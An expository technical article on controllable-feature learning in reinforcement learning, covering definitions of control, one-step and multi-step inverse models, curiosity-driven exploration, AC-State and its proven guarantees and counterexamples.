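# Learning which features of the world an agent controls, and how reliable the results are

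## What it means for an agent to control a feature

Controllable-feature learning is a family of machine-learning methods for finding the parts of the world that an agent's actions can change, starting from raw observations such as camera images. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents, such as robots and game-playing programs, that learn from the results of their actions. Most of the methods need no human labels. They use a record of the agent's observations and actions to train a neural network on a task, such as guessing which action the agent took between two images, that is hard to solve without telling the agent's effects apart from everything else. How reliable the resulting features are depends on what "control" means, and researchers have used the word in several senses.

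### States, observations and a room

The world outside the agent is its environment. At each time step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, because the state by definition includes everything about the past that affects what happens next. The agent chooses its actions by a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Usually the agent also receives a reward, a number whose total it learns to maximize, though much of the work on controllable features leaves this out.

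An agent with a camera receives an observation, which may be partial and noisy, rather than the state itself. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each of which might call for a different action. So the agent has to infer the state from what it has observed and done so far. Images are also a wasteful way to describe the state. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) uses a simulated kitchen in which each image holds 12,288 numbers, and a maze in which two numbers specify the agent's position.

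An encoder is a learned function that turns such an observation into a short list of numbers. These numbers are meant to match the latent state, which is the set of variables that drive the environment, but they are only an estimate and may leave out part of it. The encoder is trained on a log of observations and actions. The rule that chose those actions is called the behaviour policy. The log records only what followed the actions the agent took, so it doesn't show what would have followed other actions.

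Suppose a household robot works in a room. At each step it can take one of seven actions: move one pace in any of four directions, press a button, turn a tap, or do nothing (the "no-op"). When it walks into a box, the box slides. Pressing the button lights a lamp at the far end of the room one step later. The tap drains through a pipe into a cellar with no camera, and the cellar starts to flood ten steps after the robot opens the tap. A television plays all day, and the robot cannot switch it off.

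### Comparing two interventions

The plainest definition of control compares two futures. Let F be a feature, such as the position of the box. F is controllable in state s, at a horizon of k steps, if there are two available actions a and a′ for which

P(F at t+k | state s at t, do(a)) ≠ P(F at t+k | state s at t, do(a′)).

The notation do(a) means setting the action to a, overriding whatever would normally have determined it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adopts this notation from Judea Pearl's work. When k is more than one, the comparison must also specify what the robot does after its first action, either by having it follow a fixed policy or by comparing whole sequences of actions.

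The "do" matters because an action can be correlated with a feature without influencing it. If the robot has a habit of stopping whenever the television picture brightens, standing still and a bright picture go together in its log, so the action carries information about the television. But forcing the robot to stand still would not brighten the picture. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) proved in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* that if one conditions on the full state and the policy gives every action some chance, a feature depends on the action exactly when the action influences it. If the encoder has dropped the television's present picture, the state is no longer full and the guarantee no longer applies.

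Under this definition, an agent either controls a feature or does not. To measure the degree of control, Seitzer and colleagues use the mutual information between the action and the feature's next value, which is the number of bits that knowing the action contributes to predicting the feature. If the robot stands at the button and picks one of its seven actions at random, the button goes down one time in seven, and the mutual information is about 0.59 bits. If it pressed the button half the time, the mutual information would be one bit. Three paces away from the button, it is zero. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing actions, computed for the whole state instead of one feature.

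That drop to zero three paces away shows how much control depends on the state. Seitzer and colleagues start from the same observation about a robot arm and an object on a table. The arm can move the object only when the two are in contact, so over one step it controls the object in some situations and not in others. Saying that "the box is controllable" without specifying a state therefore summarizes over situations. *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (2022) makes this kind of summary, defining controllable features as those that actions predominantly affect and uncontrollable features as those that actions affect marginally or not at all. This definition is loose enough that a box the robot bumps once in a thousand steps could count as either.

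Whether an agent controls a feature also depends on the actions available to it. Heckerman and Shachter base their account of causation in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* on this point, arguing that a causal claim is incomplete until it names the decisions that could bring the change about. In their example, a person's sex at birth may count as a cause of breast cancer with respect to a decision about genetic surgery at conception, but not with respect to a decision about a sex-change operation at birth. In the room, the cellar stops being controllable if the robot can no longer turn the tap, even though the plumbing hasn't changed. Similarly, the television becomes controllable if the robot is given a remote control.

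Whether an agent controls a feature also depends on the horizon, which is how many steps ahead we look. From across the room, the robot can't move the box in one step, but it might in six. Influence can also fade with time. If the robot always returns to its charging dock in the evening, a step to the left at noon changes its position at 12:01 but not at midnight. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) plots the mutual information between a random action and a future state against the number of steps ahead, for three simulated worlds. In its mazes, actions could affect states far into the future, and agents there gained the most from coordinating their actions over time.

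Comparing probabilities can also miss control entirely. Heckerman and Shachter discuss a physician who recommends for or against a treatment. Some patients recover only if they take it, and others only if they don't. Suppose the two groups are equally common and everyone follows the advice. Half the patients then recover under either recommendation, so the two distributions are identical, even though the recommendation determines each patient's outcome. Heckerman and Shachter's criterion counts this as control because it depends on whether changing the recommendation would change the outcome in any possible state of the world. But methods that learn from logs have only the distributions, so they can't detect this control unless the logs record something that distinguishes the two groups.

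### Controllable, controlled, endogenous, responded to

If the robot stands beside the box and does nothing, the box is still controllable, because a step to the left would have moved it, but the robot did not move it. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, argue that controllability is therefore a poor thing to reward, since the agent would collect the reward for almost every action in every state. They look instead for controlled effects, which are changes made by the action the agent took, measured against the average effect of the actions it could have taken. They reject doing nothing (the no-op) as the baseline because it can have consequences too. For example, an agent that stands still beside a bomb loses health. Seitzer and colleagues knowingly accept the looser notion of controllability. By their test, an arm that moves away from an object still counts as a cause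 of where the object ends up, because another action would have touched it. Their method can therefore identify the situations in which the robot has influence, but not the actions that exercised it.

A robot cannot control a wall, but it would plan badly if it ignored one. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) therefore count as endogenous both what the agent can control, such as an object on a table, and what affects its control, such as an obstacle in the arm's way. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) drew the distinction before it had this name. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, they divided the sources of change in an agent's observations into things it controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it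 neither controls nor is affected by (such as leaves in the wind). Bastankhah and colleagues write the same split as a formula, with separate transition probabilities for each part.

Papers define "exogenous" differently. In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) call a part x of the state exogenous if its next value depends on x alone, so that the transition probabilities factor as P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | x, e, a), where e is the rest of the state. Because x can still influence e, the wall is exogenous under this definition, but it is endogenous under Lamb and colleagues' definition. Lamb and colleagues' definition is more useful for classifying the things in a room, because it groups the wall with what a planner needs and counts as exogenous only things that the robot doesn't affect and that don't affect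 what the robot can do.

When an agent responds to a feature, the influence runs from the world to the agent, the reverse of control. Carey says a policy responds to a variable if some intervention on that variable would change the agent's decision. The agent does not have to observe the variable. In Carey's example, a program predicts applicants' grades from their high school. If race influences which school a person attends, the program can respond to race without receiving it as an input. Carey also warns that Heckerman and Shachter used "responsiveness" for the opposite relation, in which a variable depends on the decision.

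Classifying the room under all four notions requires choosing a moment and a policy. In this example, the robot is standing at the button with the lamp dark, and it presses the button. Its policy is to steer around walls, seek out the box, press the button only when the lamp is dark, and stop when the television brightens. It also turns the tap whenever it passes, regardless of whether water is running. A no-op can serve as the baseline here because doing nothing at the button has no consequences of its own.

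| Item | Controllable by some sequence of actions | Controlled by this press (against a no-op) | Endogenous | Responded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's position | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Box | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Button, up or down | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lamp | yes | yes, a step later | yes | yes |
| Tap | yes | no | yes | no |
| Water in the cellar | yes | no | yes | no |
| Wall | no | no | yes | yes |
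| Television | no | no | no | yes |

The television picture will help a network learn to guess this robot's actions from its log, even though the robot has no effect on the picture. The robot can flood the cellar, by contrast, but its behaviour does not depend on whether it has done so.

### Influence that a one-step test misses

We can know exactly what an action changes at the next step and still be wrong about what it eventually changes.

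An agent can influence an object indirectly, through other objects. One step after the press, the button is down and the lamp is still dark, so a one-step comparison correctly finds a change in the button and none in the lamp. The lamp lights one step later because the button is down. Someone with an accurate one-step model of the whole room could find this indirect influence by chaining predictions from press to button and from button to lamp, but many methods never build such a model. Corcoll and colleagues point out that a network trained to infer the agent's actions can often do so from the agent's own position, and so need not represent the box that the agent pushed.

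Influence can also be delayed. If the cellar starts to flood ten steps after the robot opens the tap, a method that looks five steps ahead will report no effect. Chaining helps only if the latent state keeps track of the water in the pipe. Some methods avoid a fixed horizon by sampling the future moment at random. Bastankhah and colleagues analyse one version, in which the moment k steps ahead is chosen with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) for some number γ between 0 and 1. But choosing γ still means choosing how far to look. About 39 per cent of samples fall ten or more steps ahead, late enough to detect the flood, when γ = 0.9, but only 0.2 per cent do when γ = 0.5.

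The third difficulty is influence that never appears in the recorded observations, however long the horizon. If the data are images of the room, none of them shows the water in the cellar. Corcoll and colleagues say that under partial observation their method can find only effects that the agent observes. The theory of Bastankhah and colleagues covers only fully observed settings. Lamb and colleagues assume that no two latent states can produce the same observation, which is false if the room looks the same whether the cellar is wet or dry.

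These difficulties can occur separately or together. The effect on the lamp is indirect but quick and visible, while the effect on the cellar is indirect, delayed and unobserved.

### What the features are for

An early reason for learning which features an agent controls was to improve exploration. Pathak and colleagues wanted to reward an agent for reaching situations it could not yet predict. But an agent with that reward may never leave a television showing static, because static is always unpredictable, a problem they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. If the agent's features omit the static, it no longer earns a reward for watching it. Seitzer and colleagues reward a robot for reaching states in which it can influence an object, because a robot that moves at random seldom touches anything.

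Learning and planning also get easier when the agent can ignore what it does not affect. Dietterich and colleagues describe a mobile-phone network whose reward falls with the number of customers who lack bandwidth. Most of the variation comes from the customers, so a controller needs many trials to average it out and detect the effect of its own settings. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) builds the split between controllable and uncontrollable parts into the formal model, because the controllable part is often deterministic or well understood and the learner can then concentrate on the rest. Lamb and colleagues illustrate how much an agent might ignore with the video game *Link's Awakening*, which grew from 8 megabytes in 1993 to 5.8 gigabytes in its 2019 remake. The gameplay stayed similar, so a planner could ignore nearly all of the added data.

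Two further uses concern safety. One is to limit side effects, for instance through an impact penalty, which discourages the agent from changing the world relative to a baseline. Carey's thesis counts any influence measured against such a baseline as impact, whether or not it serves the agent's goal. A system that recommends posts, for instance, may shift its users' opinions even if this doesn't help it meet its goal. The other use is to help people oversee the agent. Lamb and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits they hope for, and the owner of the household robot would want to know what it is affecting.

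The uses differ in how much error they can tolerate. If an exploration bonus omits the cellar, the robot misses a little experience, and a planner that only has to move boxes does not need the cellar. But if a penalty on side effects omits the cellar, the robot can flood the house without being penalized. Safety uses need controlled effects as well as controllable features, because the owner cannot learn what the robot did from a list of what it could have changed.

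## Features that reveal the agent's last action

Many methods that learn, without human labels, what an agent controls build on a one-step inverse model, which is a network trained to predict the action taken between two adjacent observations. To predict well, the network has to detect something in the images that correlates with the action, most likely something the action changed.

### Training an encoder to predict the action

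Take an observation o_t from the log, the action a_t that followed, and the next observation o_{t+1}. The encoder φ processes both observations, and a second, smaller network h uses the two results to assign a probability to every available action. The loss is

L_inv = −log h(a_t | φ(o_t), φ(o_{t+1})),

averaged over the log. It is zero if h gives the true action a probability of one, and it grows as that probability falls. When actions are continuous, such as the distance to move an arm, h outputs a predicted action instead, and the loss is the squared distance from the true one. Training then works backwards from the error. It calculates how each weight in h contributed, carries the calculation through h into the encoder, and adjusts both networks so that the next guess is slightly better. No one tells the encoder what to represent. It comes to represent whatever helps h.

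Suppose the household robot picks its seven actions at random. With no input, a network predicting the last action can do no better than give each one a probability of 1/7, for a loss of log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. Now suppose the encoder supplies the robot's position. On open floor, the four moves lead to four different positions, so the network can identify each of them. Pressing, turning and doing nothing all leave the robot in place, so the network must split its prediction equally among those three. The loss is therefore 3/7 × log₂ 3, or about 0.68 bits. It can't fall further there, because the three actions produce the same picture. If the robot is at the button with its path clear, adding the button's state lowers the loss to about 0.29 bits.

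Adding the television picture does not lower the best achievable loss. The robot acts at random, so the picture has no bearing on which action the robot took. The same is true of any feature unrelated to the action.

The inverse loss does not reward the encoder for keeping the television, but it does not penalize it for doing so either. An encoder that copied the whole image, television included, would reach the same minimum. Lamb and colleagues make this point about their own method, which is why they add a bottleneck, a limit on how much information the encoder can pass on.

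A feature also counts only for the information it adds to the other features. Here the button added 0.39 bits, less than the 0.59 bits it carries by itself, because the robot's position had already ruled out four actions. This is why, as Corcoll and colleagues pointed out, the encoder need not represent a box that the robot pushes.

### Finding the player, then rewarding novelty

Interest in what an agent controls predates this technique. Developmental psychologists were writing about "contingency awareness" in infants in the 1960s. In 2012, *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling) applied the term to game-playing programs. There it means recognizing that an agent controls some aspects of a future observation while the environment alone determines the others. In *Freeway*, for instance, the player controls a chicken crossing a road but not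 the cars. Bellemare and colleagues identified which parts of the screen the player controlled and used them to build better features for estimating future reward, which they evaluated on 46 games. Their method relied on a simulator for extra training labels.

Pathak and colleagues needed only the agent's own record, because they trained their encoder with the inverse loss. They used the features to define curiosity. A forward model f predicts the next features from the present ones and the action, and the agent receives a reward for its error:

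r_t = (η/2) ‖f(φ(o_t), a_t) − φ(o_{t+1})‖²,

where η sets the scale.

They tested this in a maze of nine rooms built from the game *Doom*, where the only outside reward was for finding a vest 270 steps away. The curious agent always learned to find it, while an agent without curiosity never did. They then replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise. The curious agent still got a perfect score, but a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the maze without noise. With the vest 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of only three runs, and the pixel version failed in all three of its runs.

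Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted features that a person could look at. Their attentive dynamics model divides the screen into a 9-by-9 grid. For each cell it computes a score for every action, e(i, j), from what the cell contains and how that has changed since the last frame. It also gives each cell an attention weight α(i, j), with the weights summing to one. The predicted action probabilities are

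softmax( Σ α(i, j) · e(i, j) ),

where softmax converts scores into probabilities. The prediction is good only if the weight falls on cells where the action shows, so the cell with the most weight is an estimate of where the player is.

The estimate was usually one or two cells off in the four games where the researchers checked it against the console's memory. They used it to count visits, giving the agent a bonus of 1/√n for reaching a position it had visited n times, with separate counts for different rooms and different scores so far. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards are rare, this raised a standard learner's average score from 13 to 6,635. Using the true position and room from the console's memory gave about the same score, 6,600. On *Private Eye*, however, the learner scored 5,316 with the learned estimates and 24,296 with the true values. Many of that game's rooms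 look alike, and the system told rooms apart with a separate clustering step, so the gap isn't necessarily due to the inverse model.

Choi and colleagues also found that their loss causes a problem when the player is in mid-jump. The controls do nothing then, so no feature of the screen can reveal which one the agent pressed. They added a term that spreads out the attention when the action is unpredictable, to keep the model from confidently attending to the wrong place.

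*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) uses inverse features to record where the agent has been. It calls the encoder's output the "controllable state". At every step, the agent compares its current controllable state with those stored since the episode began, and gets a larger reward the less that state resembles its nearest neighbours. The summed similarities act as a soft visit count, so the reward again has the form of one over the square root of a count. The agent clears this memory at the start of each episode, so it can still be rewarded for returning to places it visited in earlier episodes.

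Their cleanest test of the encoder was a maze whose wall segments changed colour at random at every step, so the agent hardly ever saw the same image twice. With trained features, the agent explored each branch as far as it could and then backtracked. The same agent with an untrained encoder learned to avoid the walls but had no reason to explore, because stepping back and forth between two squares kept producing new images.

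The full agent also averaged 8,400 points on the game *Pitfall!*, where earlier methods without demonstrations or hand-made features had never scored above zero. This is weaker evidence about the features, because the agent had several other new components and trained on 35 billion frames. Badia and colleagues warn that the signal may be wrong for environments where an action's consequences take more than two steps to appear. The lamp in the robot's room is a small example of this.

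### Sensorimotor world models

In June 2026, the one-step inverse loss reappeared with a different job. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, use it to train a world model, which is a forward model that an agent can plan with by predicting where its actions would lead. Theirs makes its predictions in the encoder's output rather than in pixels. With z_t for φ(o_t) and g for the forward model, the forward loss is

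L_fwd = ‖g(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖².

By itself this loss has a useless solution. If the encoder maps every image to the same list of numbers, the next list is trivial to predict and the loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse, and they have tried many remedies, such as freezing an encoder trained on other images or forcing the encoder's outputs into a prescribed statistical distribution. Ivashkov and colleagues add the inverse loss and nothing else:

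L = L_fwd + λ L_inv.

If the encoder is constant, the inverse model gets the same input for every transition. It can then do no better than always guessing the average action, which gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the actions. To do better, it needs an encoder whose output varies with something in the images. The weight λ sets how much the inverse model's error counts relative to the forward prediction error.

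Both the forward and inverse losses train the encoder, whereas only the inverse loss did in Pathak and colleagues' design. Adding the forward loss somewhat discourages the encoder from keeping irrelevant information, which the inverse loss doesn't do. For example, encoding the position of a randomly moving dot raises the forward loss without lowering the inverse loss. This works less well for a distractor that moves predictably, such as the hand of a clock, because encoding it doesn't necessarily raise the forward loss.

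Ivashkov and colleagues tested what the encoder learns in a "dot world", where each image shows coloured dots on a white square and the action is a list of displacements. The encoder could use up to 64 output numbers. To count how many dimensions it used, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. With one steerable dot, two directions accounted for essentially all the variation, and the encoder mapped a grid of dot positions to a nearly square grid in the latent space. With λ set to zero, it mapped every position to the same point. The researchers then tried four more worlds.

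| World | What moves | Numbers in the action | Significant latent dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Two dots, steered separately | 4 | 4 |
| Coupled | Two dots that share one displacement | 2 | 2 |
| Distractor | One steered dot and one that moves at random | 2 | 2 |
| Combined | Two separately steered dots, a coupled pair and a random dot | 6 | 6 |

In all four worlds, the number of significant dimensions matched the number of controllable ones, but it also matched the number of values needed to read off the action. For the coupled pair, one dot's position would be enough to recover the shared displacement, so we can't conclude from the two dimensions that the encoder represents both dots. Outside the dot world, the count can also exceed the number of controllable quantities. The researchers found four appreciable dimensions for a simulated arm with two joints, because each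 joint angle runs in a circle, which takes two coordinates to represent without a break.

The features were good enough to plan with. In four simulated control tasks, the planner had 50 steps to reach a goal taken from 25 steps after the starting point in a recorded episode. The main comparison model used the same encoder and forward model but prevented collapse by pushing the encoder's outputs towards a Gaussian distribution. The two models did about equally well at moving between two rooms, positioning the two-joint arm, and pushing a T-shaped block. When a gripper had to move a cube, the sensorimotor model succeeded 84 per cent of the time and the Gaussian one 59 per cent.

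The features were also weakest on block-pushing. A small network trained to predict the block's orientation from the frozen features explained 88 per cent of the variance in orientation, compared with 99 per cent for the Gaussian model. The method also needs tuning for each task. The best λ ranged from 0.1 to 30, and the value that worked for the two rooms reduced planning performance for the arm almost to chance.

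No proof guarantees that this method recovers the endogenous state. Such proofs exist for inverse models that look several steps ahead, but Ivashkov and colleagues say the guarantees don't apply to their setting. The proofs they review require a finite set of endogenous states and actions, and a limit on the number of latent states the encoder can use. Sensorimotor world models have continuous states and actions, no such limit, and an inverse model that looks only one step ahead.

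### A cycle in which opposite places look the same

That last difference is serious, because an inverse model can predict every action perfectly and still confuse places that a planner has to tell apart. Lamb and colleagues give an example with six states in a ring, s₁ to s₆. Action 1 moves the agent one state forward and action 0 moves it one state back. Suppose the encoder merges each state with the one directly opposite:

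- s₁ and s₄ become i
- s₂ and s₅ become j
- s₃ and s₆ become k

A forward step from s₁ leads to s₂, and a forward step from s₄ leads to s₅, so both appear as i to j. Going through all twelve transitions in this way leaves only six distinct pairs:

| Before | After action 1 | After action 0 |
|---|---|---|
| i | j | k |
| j | k | i |
| k | i | j |

Each ordered pair occurs under exactly one action. If the encoder outputs i and then j, the agent must have gone forward, and if it outputs i and then k, the agent must have gone back. The inverse loss is therefore zero, but the encoder does not distinguish any state from the one opposite. Suppose there is a charging dock at s₁. The features for s₂ and s₅ are identical, but one step back from s₂ reaches the dock, while one step back from s₅ leads to s₄, as far from the dock as the ring allows.

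Adding a forward loss like the one in sensorimotor world models would not help. The table can be read as a perfect forward model, since the present latent state and the action always determine the next latent state. Both losses are therefore zero even with the states merged. An encoder that keeps all six states apart also scores zero, so which encoder training produces depends on things like the network's architecture and starting weights. A bottleneck favors the merged encoder, since three latent states take less information to encode than six.

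The error also occurs in practice. Lamb and colleagues had a real robot arm move at random for six hours among nine positions in a three-by-three grid, with walls between some of them and a television and flashing lights in view. They had worked out beforehand that a one-step inverse model could merge the three positions in the middle row without losing accuracy, and the trained model merged exactly those three. It discarded the television and the lights, but a probe could recover the arm's true position from the model's features only 86.75 per cent of the time, compared with 99.83 per cent for their multi-step method.

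### Good features for guessing, bad ones for deciding

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, ask what a perfect inverse model would guarantee to an agent that has to earn rewards. They assume unlimited modelling power and data from every state, so that any failure is the objective's fault. With A for the action, Z for the encoder's output just before it and Z′ for the output k steps later, they define inverse information as

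H(A | Z) − H(A | Z, Z′),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the action given only the earlier features, and the second is what remains once the later features are known too. With k = 1, the second term is the lowest value that the inverse loss can reach for a given encoder. Rakelly and colleagues call features sufficient if, whenever two states get the same features, every action has the same long-run value in both.

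In their counterexample, the agent has to take action a₀ in state s₀ and action a₁ in state s₁ to get to the reward. If the features merge these two states, the states that follow a₀ are still distinguishable from those that follow a₁. The features before and after therefore still reveal the action, and inverse information is as high as it can be. But an agent using these features has to behave the same way in s₀ and s₁, which makes it wrong in one of them. When the researchers computed the best policy available with the merged features, it earned 0.5, while the optimal policy earned 1.0.

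Requiring the features to also predict the reward in the present state does not fix this problem if s₀ and s₁ give the same reward, because the two states differ in what comes next.

Rakelly and colleagues accompanied the proof with an experiment in a simple video game, where the agent slides a paddle left and right to catch falling fruit. It controls the paddle but not the fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 random transitions, froze them, and trained agents on the resulting features. For the inverse objective, they added a bottleneck, made as tight as possible without hurting the prediction of actions, which encouraged the encoder to discard information about the fruit. With inverse features, the agents learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower score, and a decoder trained to locate the fruit made large errors. Collecting the data with an expert player instead of a random one didn't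 solve the problem, presumably because the paddle's movement still revealed the action. The researchers compare the result to a self-driving car whose features leave out the colour of a traffic light because the car doesn't control it.

Dropping the fruit and merging states are different kinds of failure. An encoder that drops the fruit is arguably working correctly, since the agent doesn't affect the fruit and a list of what the agent controls shouldn't include it. The omission is a problem for an agent trying to catch the fruit, but not for someone who only wants the list. Merging s₀ with s₁, or opposite points on the ring, is worse because it hides differences in what the agent's actions would bring about, which damages both the list and the agent's decisions.

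Rakelly and colleagues prove that a different objective, forward information, is sufficient for any reward that depends on the state. Forward information is the mutual information between the next features and the present features together with the action. Unlike the forward loss, it rewards features for being varied as well as predictable. If an agent moves at random around the six-state ring, the merged encoder has three equally likely outputs and scores log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, while an encoder that keeps all six states apart scores one bit more. However, forward information also rewards features for capturing everything else that is predictable, even if the agent has no influence on it, so in the robot's room the features would preserve every regularity in the television programme.

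## State recovered by predicting actions over several steps

An inverse model that predicts actions from observations several steps apart can distinguish places that a one-step model merges, and the television still doesn't help it predict those actions. Researchers have proved that, for one class of environments, training such a model recovers the endogenous state and leaves out everything else. The class is narrow and excludes environments where a robot can break things.

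### A world in two independent parts

Yonathan Efroni and colleagues defined this class in *Provably Filtering Exogenous Distractors Using Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2022), and called its members exogenous block Markov decision processes, or exogenous block MDPs. The latent state is a pair (s, e), with s endogenous and e exogenous, and the transition probabilities split into two factors:

P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T_e(e′ | e).

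The agent sees an observation o, drawn from a distribution q(o | s, e). The word "block" refers to the assumption that each observation can come from only one pair (s, e). This means some function maps every observation to the right s, and the encoder has to learn that function.

As Lamb and colleagues point out, this is stricter than Dietterich and colleagues' definition, because the exogenous part can't influence the rest either. The television is still exogenous, but a person who walks through the hall and gets in the robot's way belongs in s, because the person changes where the robot can move. This is true even if the robot never affects where the person goes. Lamb and colleagues also assume that s is deterministic, meaning that the present s and the action determine the next s, so a person who gets in the way and moves unpredictably fits into neither part.

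### Predicting only the first action

Lamb and colleagues' algorithm, AC-State (for Agent Control-Endogenous State), takes two observations k steps apart and predicts the first action between them. The loss is

L = −log h(a_t | φ(o_t), φ(o_{t+k}), k),

with k drawn uniformly from 1 to a maximum horizon K. The network h receives k as an input. It usually can't predict perfectly, since the agent may have had several ways to get from one place to the other.

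To see why the television doesn't help, suppose the behaviour policy ignores e. The probability of seeing o_{t+k} after first action a is then a product of three factors:

q(o_{t+k} | s_{t+k}, e_{t+k}) · P(s_{t+k} | s_t, a) · P(e_{t+k} | e_t).

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for a by multiplying it by the policy and dividing by the total over all actions. The first and last factors are the same for every action, so they cancel. The best possible prediction therefore depends only on the endogenous states, so an encoder that outputs s alone can achieve it.

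An encoder that copies the whole image can reach the minimum loss, as it can with the one-step loss. AC-State therefore chooses an encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those that reach the minimum. In practice, it approximates this rule with a bottleneck, then replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes. Counting how often each action leads from one code to another gives a map that a planner can search.

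Even an encoder with as few outputs as possible must keep different endogenous states separate, because merging them raises the loss. Take two different endogenous states, x and y, and a third state from which the agent can reach either one in exactly k steps. Choose the third state so that k is as small as possible. No single first action can then leave both x and y reachable in the remaining k − 1 steps, because the state after that action would have been a starting point with a smaller k. So knowing whether the agent ended up in x or y reveals something about its first action, and an encoder that merges them loses that information.

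The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The numbers of endogenous states and actions are finite, and endogenous transitions are deterministic.
- The agent can get from any endogenous state to any other in at most D steps. D is the diameter.
- The horizon K is at least D.
- The behaviour policy ignores e and keeps trying every action in every endogenous state.
- Data are unlimited, and the encoder is flexible enough to represent the answer.

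### Calculating long inverse models from short ones

Hutter and Hansen (2022) found in *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models* that multi-step inverse models can't, in general, be calculated from a one-step inverse model, unlike forward models, whose one-step predictions can be chained.

Their smallest counterexample has two states, A and B, and an agent that picks between two actions at random. In A, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to B. In B, both actions have the same effect. In one version of the world the agent always returns from B to A, and in another it returns only half the time. The one-step inverse model is the same in both versions, since a step from A reveals the action and a step from B reveals nothing. The versions differ over two steps if the agent starts in A and ends in B. If it always returns from B, it must have stayed in A first. If it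 returns half the time, it is equally likely to have stayed in A first or to have gone straight to B and remained there.

Hutter and Hansen proved that a one-step inverse model and the policy can determine the full dynamics only if there are at least as many actions as states. The household robot, with seven actions and thousands of states, does not meet this condition. Adding a two-step inverse model is usually enough to determine the dynamics. It was enough in every grid world they tried, each with 24 states and five actions, but they also constructed cases where no fixed number of extra steps is enough. In their setting, the states are known in advance. Someone who first learns an encoder has an easier problem in one respect, because they can then estimate the forward dynamics by counting transitions in the log.

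### An arm, nine mazes and a house

Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on the robot arm that had revealed the one-step inverse model's mistake. From 14,000 random moves, AC-State learned features from which a probe recovered the arm's position almost perfectly. The transition probabilities in its map were off by 0.52 per cent on the researchers' measure, compared with 16.6 per cent for the one-step model. An autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct the image, used its capacity to encode the television and the lights, so a probe on its features found the right position only 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing among nine positions.

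The second test put nine mazes side by side in one image, with an agent moving at random in each, but recorded only one agent's actions. AC-State identified that agent's position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples and ignored the other eight agents. In a harder version, a third of the actions sent the agent back to a corner, so a random agent had a 1.7 per cent chance of lasting ten steps without a reset. Random exploration reached no more than a quarter of the states in 25,000 steps. When the researchers used AC-State's map to pick rarely visited states and plan routes to them, the agent reached all 68 states.

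In that run, the method only approximated the fewest-outputs rule. The encoder used 77 to 79 codes for the 68 states, so some states had more than one code. When the researchers allowed only 50 codes, the agent explored 81 per cent of the maze and the error in its map rose to 25 per cent.

In the third test, an agent moved at random through a simulator built from photographs of real houses, while the camera tilted up or down at random. From 20,000 moves, AC-State learned features that kept the agent's position and discarded the tilt, while the comparison methods kept both. This test was probably easier than the one with the arm, because the "action" the network had to predict was the next viewpoint, so the training labels already corresponded to places in the house.

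In all three tests the agent moved nothing except itself (or its camera), and it could always get back to where it had been.

### Two states that only a fourth step separates

The proof assumed that any two states have a common starting point within D steps, but Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) showed in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that this is not always true. They define the witness distance of two states as the smallest k for which some state has a path of exactly k steps to each of them. This distance can exceed the diameter D because it requires two paths of the same length, while the shortest paths used to calculate the diameter can have different lengths.

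Their example has four states. From a, one action leads to b and the other to d. Both actions lead from b to c, and from c or d back to a. Any state can be reached from any other within three steps, and getting from b to d takes all three, so D is 3. The table shows where the choice at a can lead.

| Steps after leaving a | Possible states if the agent went to b | Possible states if it went to d |
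|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d |
| 2 | c | a |
| 3 | a | b or d |
| 4 | b or d | a or c |

In the first three rows, c and d never appear together. With K = 3, an encoder can give them the same code without raising the loss, because the network is given k, which is enough to determine which of the two is possible. The fewest-outputs rule then favours merging them. But the fourth row shows that the agent controls which of the two it is in. If c held the charger and d were the top of a staircase, the learned map would not show that the robot can choose between them.

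A longer horizon fixes this example, so the next question is how long it must be. In the four-state graph, the agent can return to a in two steps (through d) or three (through b and c), so it can combine these loops to return in any number of steps from two upwards. In any environment where the lengths of the loops through a state have no common factor, combining loops similarly allows a return in every sufficiently large number of steps. Levine and colleagues showed that such a state has a set of loops whose lengths have no common factor, each at most 2D + 1 steps long and the shortest at most D + 1. A theorem of Issai Schur on sums of whole numbers then implies that the agent can return in exactly n steps for every n from 2D² upwards. An agent that starts at one of two states can use these loops to fill time, and it needs at most D further steps to reach the other. Every finite witness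 distance is therefore at most 2D² + D.

For D = 3, the bound is 21, although the true value is 4. If the farthest trip in a house takes 20 steps, the safe horizon is 820. The bound can't be improved by much in general, because Levine and colleagues also constructed environments in which AC-State fails until K is about D²/2.

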